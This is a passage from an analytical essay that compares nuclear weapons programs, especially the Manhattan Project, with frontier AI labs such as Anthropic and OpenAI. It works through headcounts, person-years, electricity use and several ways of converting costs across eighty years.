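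China looks like a counterexample, so Hymans studied it closely. Mao Zedong's government interfered in almost everything, yet China tested a bomb after nine years. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the program and found ways to shield its scientists from politics. He also finds that the work went well when officials around President Liu Shaoqi, who favored orderly administration, had more influence, and badly when Mao's allies did.

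Hymans argued that money did not make up for bad management. In a lecture at the University of Louisville, he said that the developing countries that failed to build nuclear weapons had outspent the developed countries that succeeded, according to UofL News' *Grawemeyer winner says scientists hold key to nuclear weapons success*. Iraq and South Africa fit that pattern. Iraq's program failed despite reportedly costing 25 to 50 times as much as South Africa's successful one, and the gap remains large after allowing for the exchange rate.

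Still, ample resources are the first item on Hymans's list, and he gives no reason to think that a program without them could succeed through autonomy and pride alone. His argument suggests that size is a bad predictor of success among programs that already have enough people and money. Most governments that seriously pursue a bomb can probably provide enough of both.

### Problems with the evidence

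With only seventeen projects, single countries have a large effect on the averages. Without North Korea, the average for the later successes falls from 17 years to between 11 and 12. The result also depends on what counts as success. Hymans treats North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and its 2009 test as the first that worked. He counts South Africa as a success from 1979, when it had a device that no aircraft could deliver.

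Some cases fit the theory badly. Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist in the debate with McAllister and colleagues, points out that the Soviet program under Stalin was the second-fastest in history. The United States scores lower than Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses, but its program was the fastest. Fuhrmann also finds it hard to explain American speed without the urgency of the Second World War.

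Hymans replied that the index is crude and that "institutions are not destiny". He argues that Soviet leaders respected the autonomy of their nuclear scientists even though they ran a dictatorship. This may well be true, but it makes the theory much less useful for prediction. Outsiders can see what kind of government a country has, but they usually need inside information to find out whether its scientists are free to do their work. A historian who already knows that the bomb worked may also be inclined to see more freedom than there was.

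South Africa is also a difficult case for his argument. Its institutions were strong by his measure, and it built a device quickly. But Kelley describes scientists, engineers and soldiers who barely cooperated, and he blames poor communication and unclear goals for much of what went wrong. Good management may explain how South Africa built its first device, but it doesn't describe the following decade very well.

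The Iraqi evidence can support nearly the opposite conclusion. Kampani notes that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they achieved little. He thinks Hymans neglects Iraq's weak industry and shortage of trained people. He also asks why a badly governed state succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons but not with a nuclear bomb.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics* offers another explanation. She wrote in War on the Rocks that neither Saddam nor Libya's Muammar Gaddafi knew anything about nuclear science, and that their scientists told them only part of what was happening. According to the Arms Control Association's *Books of Note* (2016), both rulers had weakened their state institutions to protect their power, which left them unable to check whether the work was making progress. If she is right, Iraq's program suffered before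 1987 from too little supervision rather than too much.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame organization rather than a shortage of money, so either account supports the view that a program's size is a poor guide to what it can achieve. Hymans's account implies that leaders should protect experts from interference, while Braut-Hegghammer's implies that leaders need an independent way to check the experts' claims. A program could do both by having qualified scientists from outside the project review the work, but secrecy makes that difficult.

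Foreign help further complicates the comparison, because a count of domestic staff misses the people in other countries who did part of the work. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole enrichment technology from the Netherlands in 1974 and bought equipment through a network of mostly European suppliers, as Kelley recounts. South Africa bought machine tools and furnaces abroad, though Albright found that it relied on imports less than Iraq or Pakistan did.

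Hymans replies that foreign help benefits well-run programs much more than badly run ones, which it can even harm. He argues that peaceful nuclear cooperation contributed to Yugoslavia's failure because it gave the country's best scientists contacts abroad, and many of them left. Fuhrmann doubts that this happened often and thinks that countries such as Iraq and Libya would have done better with more help in training people. Hymans cites statistical work by Alexander Montgomery that supports his view. With so few programs to analyze, neither can claim to have settled the question.

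A more serious problem with using the failed programs as evidence is that some faced bombing, war or sanctions. War ended Iraq's program, Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States pressed South Korea to stop. Because other countries used force or pressure against these three of the six abandoned projects, their failure is weak evidence of whether they were too small, too large or badly run.

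The early programs faced much less outside pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, the year the success rate in Hymans's data begins to fall. Later programs had to hide their factories and smuggle equipment. Armscor made many parts itself to keep the work secret, and Albright reports that this helped stretch the redesign of its weapons over several years. Hymans considers the treaty and the threat of attack, and concludes that neither satisfactorily explains the decline. Fuhrmann thinks he dismisses rival explanations too quickly, on the basis of a few contrary examples. That criticism seems fair, because bad management and outside pressure both became more common after 1970, and 17 cases are too few to separate their effects.

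### What a larger program gets

The two largest programs were also the fastest. The United States took three years and the Soviet Union four, each with roughly half a million people. Both governments were in a great hurry, so size may have been partly a result of urgency. But both acted on that urgency by hiring enormous numbers of people to build plants quickly.

South Africa had a device almost as quickly, five years after its 1974 decision, but that 1979 device was fit only for an underground test. Weapons that met its own standards for delivery by aircraft came 13 or 14 years after the decision. South Africa also produced bombs more slowly. It completed six devices in about a decade, while the United States exploded three in less than four weeks in the summer of 1945 and had the factories to keep making more.

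So the view is most accurate about whether a program will succeed at all. Size is a better predictor of how soon it will succeed and how much it will produce. A government that wants a few weapons and can wait ten years may need only a few thousand person-years from its weapons and enrichment staff, while one that wants an arsenal quickly needs far more. Iraq's program shows that extra people do not guarantee speed, but no country has built a bomb in less than five years without them.

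A weapons program also needs a minimum number of staff, and money alone does not secure them. Libya started with almost nothing, but its oil revenue let it buy what it needed, according to a review of Braut-Hegghammer's book in The New York Review of Books. Khan's network sold it drawings and instructions for a weapon. Even so, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation reports from a seminar with Braut-Hegghammer that nearly every Libyan initiative stalled at once, mainly because the program struggled to find staff. Libya gave up after 33 years without a bomb, though its officials had believed at one point that they were five years from one.

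## How to count outsourced hardware, energy and labor

Much of the disagreement over whether AI labs are small or enormous is about what to count as part of the organization. Anthropic has one twenty-fourth as many people as the Manhattan Project had at its peak, but only if the count includes the workers who built Oak Ridge and Hanford and excludes those who build Anthropic's data centers.

A fair comparison needs the same boundary on both sides. There are three reasonable places to draw it:

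- The *design team* is the people who work out how to make the product. For the bomb that means Los Alamos, and for a lab it means the staff outside sales.
- The *team and its plants* adds everyone who builds or runs the main facilities, such as the uranium plants at Oak Ridge or the data centers that a lab rents.
- The *full supply chain* also adds the people who make what those facilities buy, including ore, electricity, magnets and chips.

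| Boundary | Manhattan Project | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Design team | About 4,000 people, late 1945 | 3,700–4,400 people, September 2026 |
| Team and its plants | 125,310 people, June 1944 | Perhaps 22,000–48,000 people |
| Full supply chain | About 216,000 person-years in 1944 | About 231,000 person-years a year, at the 2026 rate of spending |

The two design teams are about the same size, and so are the two supply chains. If the plants are included, the bomb project was roughly three to six times as large. The figures in the lower right of the table are rough estimates, and the second depends heavily on what Anthropic buys.

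### What the Manhattan Project bought

The Manhattan Project made its own fissile material, but it bought much of what went into the plants. The magnets at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, needed huge coils of highly conductive metal. Wartime demand for copper, the obvious choice, far exceeded the national supply, according to the account that Isegoria reproduces. The project therefore borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury and later returned almost all of it. No count of the project's workers includes the miners and refiners who had produced that silver.

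The same is true of the Congolese miners who dug much of the uranium. A Belgian mining company had already shipped about 1,200 tons of their ore to a warehouse on Staten Island, and the Army bought it in 1942. Ordinary manufacturers made the equipment. Allis-Chalmers in Wisconsin built magnets for Y-12, and Chrysler in Detroit made the large vessels that held the porous barriers for K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant. The payroll figures probably leave out most of the factory workers at companies like these.

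Some help came from other parts of the government. The FBI checked the backgrounds of people in war work, and in 1942 it received 110,000 name-check requests a month, according to a source that Wellerstein quotes. Only some of those requests concerned the bomb, and it is hard to say how much of the clerks' time should count toward the project.

Counting suppliers and support workers can easily produce too large a figure. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's article suggested that, with all of them included, one could argue that 10% of the American workforce was helping to make the bomb at the beginning of 1945. That would have been more than five million people. The true figure must have been far lower, because the project spent $939 million in 1944, or less than $180 per person, while a laborer at Hanford earned about $250 a month.

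### Electricity

The best-known exaggeration is that Oak Ridge consumed about one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, made this claim in his 1987 autobiography, and the National Park Service still quotes him on a sign at the site, *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* checked the claim against wartime records. Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its busiest month of the war, or an average of 269 megawatts. That was about 0.9% of the country's monthly generation of about 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours.

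Nichols's figure of one-seventh of national generation is also more than Oak Ridge's supplier could have produced. One-seventh would have been more than 4,300 megawatts. Oak Ridge got its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility whose plants had a total capacity of 2,507 megawatts at the end of the war.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the TVA's capacity. The lines into Oak Ridge could carry 310 megawatts, about one-eighth of what the TVA could generate. Reed points out in *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* that the mistake has lasted partly because several editions of an Energy Department booklet repeated it.

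At Oak Ridge, the Y-12 plant alone consumed about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between November 1943 and July 1945, roughly 100 times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released. These figures exclude Hanford because it drew its power from dams in the Northwest.

A large AI data center uses far more power than Oak Ridge did. Berg and Ho assumed in July 2025 that developers would build 3.4 gigawatts of capacity at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 gigawatts at Homer City, Pennsylvania, though they cautioned that the plans were changing. Those are about 13 and 17 times Oak Ridge's average draw in August 1945. But American power plants now generate roughly 4,400 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 16 times as much as during the war. Running at full power all year, Homer City would use about 0.9% of the country's electricity, the same share as Oak Ridge did.

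One lab can have contracts for several sites of this size. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investment firm's profile of Anthropic, lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. If the suppliers deliver all of it, Anthropic will have more than 30 times the power Oak Ridge used.

Power use is a good measure of an AI project's physical scale but a poor substitute for a headcount. A modern power plant needs few workers for each megawatt it produces, so a lab that uses 30 times as much electricity needs far fewer than 30 times as many people to generate it.

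### Who stands behind a lab

Most of the labor behind an AI lab goes into its chips and data centers. The headcounts in the first four rows below come from the companies' annual reports, and the last two come from press reports and a company announcement. Most have probably grown since.

| Role | Example | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Nvidia | About 36,000 (January 2025) |
| Chip maker | TSMC | More than 80,000 (end of 2024) |
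| Maker of chip-making machines | ASML | About 44,000 (end of 2024) |
| Memory maker | Micron | About 48,000 (August 2024) |
| Data center builders | The Abilene site | More than 6,000 (2025) |
| Contract data workers | Mercor | More than 30,000 (2025) |

ASML is a Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuit patterns onto chips. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write training examples and grade models' answers.

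The rows add up to about 244,000 people, nearly twice the Manhattan Project's peak, even though the table has only one company for each role. But TSMC also makes phone chips, Micron also makes memory for ordinary laptops, and ASML sells machines to all kinds of chip makers. Adding whole companies to a lab's headcount would therefore overstate it, as would counting every Chrysler worker in 1944 as part of the Manhattan Project.

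Data workers raise a different problem because many work part-time. Mercor announced in late 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That is roughly 18,000 hours of work a day, or 2,000 to 3,000 full-time jobs. Counting each contractor as a full-time worker would overstate the labor at least tenfold, while leaving contractors out, as Epoch AI does, understates it.

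The construction workers at Abilene are easier to assign to a lab because they were all building one site, mainly for OpenAI. The part under construction in 2025 was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts, so it took roughly 5,000 builders per gigawatt. At that rate, Anthropic's 8.5 gigawatts from Amazon, Google and Broadcom would need about 43,000 builders if all of it were built at once, or 17,000 if only two-fifths were under construction at any one time. Adding Anthropic's own 5,300 employees gives the range of 22,000 to 48,000 for the team and its plants.

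The real number could easily be outside that range. The range leaves out the people who run the finished data centers, who are far fewer than the builders, and the sites that Anthropic rents from Microsoft and SpaceX. On the other hand, Amazon's 5 gigawatts is a maximum that may take many years to reach.

### Assigning a share

For a supplier with many customers, the usual method is to assign workers in proportion to sales. If a lab accounts for 2% of a company's revenue, 2% of the company's employees count toward the lab.

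TSMC told investors that AI chips brought in a little under 15% of its revenue in 2024. The same share of its 80,000 employees would be about 12,000 people making AI chips for all customers. OpenAI has 11% to 14% of the world's AI compute, so its share of that labor would be equivalent to perhaps 1,300 to 1,700 people.

This method works less well when a supplier sells very different things. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. If the payments came to $16 billion, they were nearly 6% of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $282 billion, which would assign OpenAI about 13,000 of Microsoft's 228,000 employees. Many Microsoft employees write or sell office software and games, so running OpenAI's servers probably takes fewer than 13,000 people. But Microsoft also buys the chips in those servers from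 other companies, whose workers this calculation misses.

Adding up the sales of every company in the supply chain counts some of the same money more than once. Suppose a lab pays a cloud company $100 in rent. The cloud company pays $70 of that to a chip designer, which pays $20 to a chip factory, which pays $5 to a machine maker. The four companies' sales total $195, but the lab spent only $100.

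Counting only what each company keeps after paying its suppliers, known as its *value added*, avoids this. In the example, the companies keep $30, $50, $15 and $5, which adds up to $100. Every dollar a lab spends ends up as value added somewhere in the chain, as wages or profit. A country's GDP is the total value added by all its producers, which makes a shortcut possible.

### Turning money into person-years

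Dividing a country's GDP by the number of people at work gives the average output per worker. If a program's suppliers are about as productive as the rest of the economy, then

person-years = annual spending ÷ output per worker.

The economy of the same year supplies the output per worker, so the estimate needs no adjustment for inflation.

For the Manhattan Project in 1944, the calculation multiplies the project's share of GDP by US civilian employment. Berg and Ho put the share at 0.4% at its peak, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1942 to date* lists 53.96 million employed civilians that year. The product is about 216,000 person-years. The share is rounded, and a true value of 0.35% or 0.45% would give 189,000 or 243,000.

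The Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026) gives an annual GDP of $33.01 trillion for 2026. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official figures, shows 6.9 million Americans unemployed in November, or 4.0% of the labor force. The labor force was therefore about 172.5 million people, of whom 165.6 million had jobs, and output per worker was about $199,000.

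Anthropic's third-quarter expenses were $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was more than its expenses for the whole first half, so an estimate of its annual expenses depends on which months it is based on.

| Organization and period | Spending at an annual rate | Output per worker | Person-years a year |
|---|---|---|---|
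| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $939 million | $4,350 | 216,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34 billion | $188,000 | 181,000 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $34 billion | $199,000 | 170,000 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $46 billion | $199,000 | 231,000 |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $70 billion | $199,000 | 351,000 |

The OpenAI row is based on Cape Fear Advisors' cost figure, GDP in the third quarter of 2025, and the assumption that as many people were working then as in late 2026.

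The Manhattan Project's payroll averaged roughly 115,000 people in 1944. Subtracting that from the estimate of its total labor leaves about 100,000 person-years for the companies that sold it materials, equipment and power, so nearly half of the labor was outside the payroll. Wellerstein calculates that the peak payroll was about 0.2% of the American labor force, half the project's share of GDP, which also suggests that the payroll left out a large share of the labor. For Anthropic, about 98% of the labor is outside the payroll.

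### What distorts the estimate

The method assumes that $199,000 buys a year of one person's work, but much of what Anthropic pays for doesn't fit that average, including its own staff. Franzen puts the company's personnel spending at $3.15 billion for the first half of 2026. At an annual rate, the formula converts that to nearly 32,000 person-years, though Anthropic had no more than about 5,300 employees. The formula overcounts them because they are paid far more than the average worker produces.

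Sales, marketing and partnerships cost another $3.17 billion, or about 32,000 person-years at an annual rate. A stricter count excludes this spending and the $2.4 billion cost of serving the models, because the Army had no customers.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Person-years a year |
|---|---|
| All spending | 170,000 |
| After counting its own staff as 5,300 people | 144,000 |
| After also removing sales, marketing and partnerships | 112,000 |
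| After also removing the cost of serving customers | 88,000 |

On this stricter count, developing Anthropic's models took about two-fifths as much labor as the Manhattan Project did in 1944. The count leaves out sales work, which makes it better for measuring how much work it takes to create a model. But sales pay for the research, so someone who considers frontier AI the larger effort could reasonably include sales work when asking how large a company must be to stay at the frontier.

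**Suppliers' profits** lower the true figure further. Average output per worker already includes ordinary profits, so only unusually large profits, such as those of chip companies, have this effect. Nvidia's revenue is $7.2 million per employee, so a billion dollars of sales corresponds to about 140 of its employees, while the formula gives about 5,000 person-years. Some of the difference is work at TSMC and the memory makers, but a lot of it is profit.

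The roughly $6.5 billion spent in the first half of the year on compute that did not serve customers accounts for about 66,000 of the 88,000 person-years. If 80% of that money paid for equipment, in line with Tully's figure for data centers, and half the price of the equipment was extra profit, the estimate would fall by about 26,000 person-years. The bomb project needs little correction for extra profit. DuPont, for example, took a fee of one dollar for its work at Hanford.

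**Lower foreign wages** raise the labor estimate. TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, and memory makers employ many people in South Korea. Where output per worker is a third of the American figure, a dollar pays for about three times as much labor. If a fifth of the same compute spending went to such places, it would add about 26,000 person-years and cancel the correction for profits. Both fractions are guesses, so the two effects may not be that close in size, but they do offset each other to some degree.

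**Prices and accounting charges** inflated the person-year estimate for the third quarter of 2026 in particular. The high price of the compute that Anthropic rented at short notice raised costs without adding labor. So did the $2.0 billion of donation charges that Rijo reports, which at an annual rate account for 40,000 of the 351,000 person-years.

**Timing** may be the largest distortion, because a lab pays much of its rent in different years from when the work is done. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month. The formula would count that as about 187,000 person-years a year, though part of the capacity was finished before Anthropic rented it. Across the industry, the formula instead undercounts current labor, because the labs will pay later for much of what is being built now. Other companies are building $225 billion to $300 billion of equipment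 a year for OpenAI and Anthropic, which equals 1.1 to 1.5 million person-years. Even if half of that money went to profits, the two labs would have several times as much labor behind them as the Manhattan Project had in 1944.

The estimate for the bomb project is probably too low. GDP in 1944 included the pay of more than 11 million people in uniform, but the worker count covers only civilians. Adding the armed forces to the count lowers output per worker and raises the estimate to about 260,000.

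The errors in both estimates are so large that the nearly equal totals for the Manhattan Project and Anthropic are partly luck. The calculation is accurate enough to show that a frontier lab runs on the labor of more than a few thousand people, but not whether Anthropic or the Manhattan Project used more labor.

### The disclosures that would settle the count

The most useful missing number is the hours that people work at each data center. American employers already have to total their workers' hours every year for federal injury records, so the companies that build and operate a site could publish them with little extra work. The site's owner would also have to state what share of it each lab rents. Together, these figures would allow a count of a lab's staff and data center workers that could be compared with the Manhattan Project's count of 125,310 in June 1944.

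A lab could supply the rest of that count itself by reporting its staff in person-years, separating research from serving and sales, and stating how many person-years went into each model. It could also ask the companies that hire its data workers to report paid hours by country, which would replace the inflated counts of everyone who ever signed up.

The full supply chain is harder to count. Chip designers would have to disclose how much of their AI revenue came from each lab, including sales through cloud companies, and how much profit they made on it. Chip and memory makers would have to report the hours their factories spent on AI products. Suppliers have good reason to keep the profit figures secret, since their customers would use them to bargain for lower prices.

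## How to compare the money across eighty years

The $2 billion that the United States spent on the bomb is worth about $30 billion today by one standard method and almost $300 billion by another. A comparison in dollars, unlike one in person-years, depends on this conversion, which can make a single AI lab look larger than the whole Manhattan Project or several times smaller.

### Four conversions

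| Method | Formula | Whole project ($2 billion) | 1944 alone ($939 million) | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | Amount × 337.5 ÷ 17.6 | $38 billion | $18 billion | How much household shopping the money could buy |
| GDP price index | Amount × 133.8 ÷ 8.89 | $30 billion | $14 billion | How much it could buy of everything the economy makes, including machinery and buildings |
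| Wages | Amount × 15.9 × (1.47 to 1.75) | $47–56 billion | $22–26 billion | How much production workers' labor it could buy |
| GDP share | Amount ÷ $224.4 billion × $33.01 trillion | $294 billion | $138 billion | How large a part of the economy it took up |

The consumer price row uses the 1944 index from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913* and the October 2026 index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

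The GDP price index is a country's output at current prices divided by the same output at fixed prices. American output in 1944 was $224.4 billion at 1944 prices, according to DBnomics' *[A191RC-A] Gross domestic product (line 1)*, and $2.52 trillion at 2017 prices, according to DBnomics' *[A191RX-A] Gross domestic product (GDP) (line 1)*. The index for 1944 is therefore 8.89, on a scale where 2017 is 100. The same division gives about 129.4 for the third quarter of 2025, and growth rates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) bring the index to about 133.8 by the spring of 2026.

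The wage row is the least certain. Wellerstein used a measure of production workers' pay to convert the project's cost to 2012 dollars, which multiplied it by 15.9. Since then, wages have risen 47% if they have only kept up with consumer prices, or 75% if they have kept up with output per worker. On that basis, a Hanford laborer who earned $1.05 an hour would earn $25 to $29 today, which seems about right for construction work.

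All four rows treat the $2 billion as if the Army had spent it all in 1944. Converting each year's spending separately changes the results by less than 2%.

In *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, the economic historians Officer and Williamson prefer the GDP price index to consumer prices for government projects. Wellerstein agreed in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), since "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods." In 2013 he switched to the labor measure because most of the work was construction. Both choices are defensible, and gaps like the one between them are common for old projects. Officer and Williamson give the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. In 2011 that was worth $507 million by the GDP price index, $2.15 billion by production workers' wages and about $8.1 billion by GDP share.

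Wartime prices are also a poor starting point. The government controlled many prices in 1944, and consumer prices rose 8.5% in 1946 and 14.4% in 1947 as the controls ended. Starting from the 1947 indexes instead would make the $2 billion worth $30 billion by consumer prices and $23 billion by the GDP price index. These figures are lower limits, because some of the postwar inflation would have happened even without the earlier controls.

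News stories usually adjust only for inflation. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares a Manhattan Project cost of about $36 billion with nearly $1.6 trillion of investment in AI since 2013, a ratio of 44 to one. Converting the bomb's cost by its share of GDP instead would cut the ratio to between five and six. The $1.6 trillion also covers more than a decade of investment in a whole industry, while the Manhattan Project spent nearly all its money in about three years.

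No conversion shows what the project could buy with its money. A reader commented below Wellerstein's article on the project's cost that all the world's central banks together could not have bought a gram of plutonium in 1941.

### The project's share of GDP

The Manhattan Project spent $939.4 million in 1944, and American GDP that year was $224,447 million. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.00419, or 0.42%, which most writers round to 0.4%. The share was 0.17% in 1943, 0.27% in 1945 and 0.12% in 1946, so the famous figure describes a single year. (With the unrounded share, the estimate of the project's labor in 1944 rises from 216,000 person-years to about 226,000.)

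GDP share gives such a large result because the economy has grown in three ways since 1944. Prices are about 15 times as high, each worker produces about 3.2 times as much, and about 3.1 times as many civilians have jobs. Multiplying the three gives roughly 147, the factor that turns $2 billion into $294 billion. Adjusting for inflation accounts only for the rise in prices. Adjusting for both prices and output per worker gives about $96 billion.

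Williamson, in *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value of a U.S. Dollar Amount*, calls a project's cost as a share of GDP its "economy cost" and interprets it as the project's importance to society as a whole. This is the right measure of how much a country gave up for a project, but a bad measure of how much the project can build, because the same factory is a smaller share of GDP in a larger economy.

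War production had also swollen the economy of 1944. Output fell by about an eighth over the next two years, after adjusting for inflation. In an economy the size of 1946's, the bomb's peak share of output would have been 0.48%. But the bomb looked cheap to the people paying for it, because the United States spent roughly $300 billion on the Second World War and less than 1% of that went to the bomb.

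### What a national project could buy

In their July 2025 study, Berg and Ho estimated what the United States could get by giving AI a similar share of its economy. For the calculation they used the peak of the Apollo program, which was about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, twice their $122 billion for the bomb project. They assumed that the government would spend that much for three years and then use all the chips for a single training run lasting 100 days:

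0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips doing 30% more computing per dollar each year. A dollar's worth of chips performs 22 billion operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. A training run uses only about 40% of the chips' capacity, and less precise arithmetic doubles their speed.

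The formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which is almost 6,000 times Berg and Ho's figure for GPT-4. The number of operations is proportional to spending, so spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share would buy half as many, or nearly 3,000 times the GPT-4 figure.

Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales forward and assumed that the government pooled the AI chips in the United States. This second method gave about 27 million H100 equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. A training run of that size would be about 500 times as large as the largest at the time and about two years ahead of the trend.

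The sales projection came to about $230 billion a year, which is close to the Apollo level even without a national project. Much of the benefit of a national project would therefore come from putting the chips under one organization. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move progress forward by about a year.

Their estimate of the money was too low, if anything. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TS Lombard that American spending on AI and data centers will reach about 2% of GDP in 2026, more than twice the Apollo share. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that 36 to 48 million H100 equivalents will be running worldwide by the end of 2026, so private companies may by then have most of the computing power a national project was supposed to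 pool a year later. The companies don't run these chips as one system, and they use many of them for other things.

The study also leaves out the effect of such large purchases on prices. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts show that the company paid well above its usual rates for compute it needed at short notice. A government trying to buy even faster would probably get fewer chips per dollar than the formula assumes.

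### AI spending against the 1944 peak

In 2026, 0.42% of GDP is $138 billion a year. The table compares that with AI spending at several levels. The lab figures are third-quarter adjusted costs multiplied by four.

| Effort | Yearly rate | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $58 billion | 0.17% |
| OpenAI | $84 billion | 0.25% |
| *Manhattan Project in 1944* | *$138 billion in today's economy* | *0.42%* |
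| OpenAI and Anthropic together | About $140 billion | 0.43% |
| Equipment that other companies are building for those two labs | $225–300 billion | 0.7–0.9% |
| US investment in AI and data centers | About $650 billion | 2% |

By this measure, no single lab with published or reported accounts has reached the bomb project's peak, but the two largest spenders combined have. The near tie is partly a coincidence of timing, because both labs are growing so fast. Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because the labs' rent eventually pays for the equipment.

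GDP share gives only a sense of scale here, because many of the chips come from Taiwan and not all of this money counts toward American output. The industry row also includes spending that has little to do with frontier models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the big cloud companies' capital spending goes to maintaining existing systems and to reserving power and buildings for later. Even if only a quarter of the industry's investment went to frontier AI, it would come to about $160 billion a year, slightly more than the 1944 peak.

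One lab could pass the peak of 0.42% of GDP fairly soon. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year to an annual rate of close to $40 billion now. At that pace, its compute spending alone would reach the peak around the summer of 2027. The trend may not last that long, because fourfold growth would mean spending roughly $100 billion in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in that period, so it would have to rent much more compute than it has signed for.

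### Gross cost, net cost and research cost

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure what an AI lab costs, because it has paying customers. The bomb project had no customers, so they all give the same figure for it.

| Cost at an annual rate, as a share of US GDP | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | OpenAI, April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | 0.42% | 0.10% | 0.23% |
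| Research cost alone | 0.42% | 0.04–0.06% | Not disclosed |
| Cost net of revenue | 0.42% | 0.004% | 0.13% |

*Gross cost* is everything the lab spends. It measures the resources the lab uses, whoever pays for them. Anthropic's gross cost was $17 billion in the first half of 2026.

*Research cost* leaves out sales and the running of finished models, so it is the best of the three measures for judging what it takes to create a model. For Anthropic in that half-year, it was at least $6.5 billion counting only compute that did not serve customers, and perhaps as much as $9.7 billion with researchers' pay. As a share of GDP, that was between an eleventh and a seventh of the bomb program's peak.

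The table uses the cost of the whole Manhattan Project as the cost of creating a bomb because its plants served a purpose similar to a lab's research compute. A narrower count, limited to Los Alamos and the other research sites, comes to $144 million, or about $2.2 billion when adjusted by the GDP price index. Anthropic spent at least three times as much on research in six months, but the comparison is lopsided because Anthropic's figure includes rent for its machines and the bomb figure leaves out the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

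*Net cost* is cost minus revenue, the amount investors had to pay for the year's work. Anthropic lost $693 million on its operations in the half-year, so its customers covered about 96% of its operating costs. OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its adjusted costs between April and September, and investors had to cover the remaining $21 billion.

A lab's gross cost (what it spends) and net cost (what it loses after revenue) can move in opposite directions. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI based that total on projections of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion loss, which it took from The Information. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $34.5 billion, more than triple the 2025 total, but lost about $1.3 billion, roughly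 three-quarters less than in 2025.

Net cost is the figure to use for judging whether private investors could pay for a Manhattan Project. It is nearly meaningless as a measure of how much labor and equipment a lab uses, because the chips draw the same power whether a customer or an investor pays for them.

### Buying, renting and promising to pay

Renting spreads a lab's costs over several years, and applying the same terms to the Manhattan Project shows roughly how much difference that makes. If a landlord had built the project's plants for $1.38 billion and rented them to the Army at cost for five years from mid-1944, the Army would have paid about $415 million in rent and $508 million for operations by the end of 1945. The same plants and bombs would have appeared to cost $920 million instead of $1.89 billion.

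The effect is just as large for AI. Anthropic's $125.2 billion equipment lease equals 0.38% of GDP if it is all counted in the year the equipment arrives, which is almost the bomb program's peak share. Spread over the lease's five years, it is less than 0.08% a year. Counting equipment when it is built is closer to how the Army kept its accounts, which is why the table above includes the $225 billion to $300 billion row. The lab's expenses are a better measure of what it can afford.

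Purchase commitments are easier to misuse. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is spread over nineteen years and averages about $47 billion a year, or 0.14% of today's GDP. The later payments will also come out of a larger economy. Dividing the whole total by one year's GDP instead gives 2.7%, more than six times the bomb's peak share. A commitment reflects how much a lab expects to need, so it should be compared with the 1942 forecast of a $400 million bomb project, not with the $2 billion the Army actually spent.

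### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model was an honest figure, but probably the most misleading one in recent AI history. The Manhattan Project spent that much every three and a half hours in 1944, adjusted for inflation using the GDP price index.

DeepSeek's figure left out the earlier research and experiments, salaries, data and the cost of running the finished model. It priced chip time at a rental rate, so it included a share of the cost of the chips, but only for the hours used in the final run. A similar figure for the Hiroshima bomb might include a few months' rent for the Oak Ridge plants and nothing for Los Alamos.

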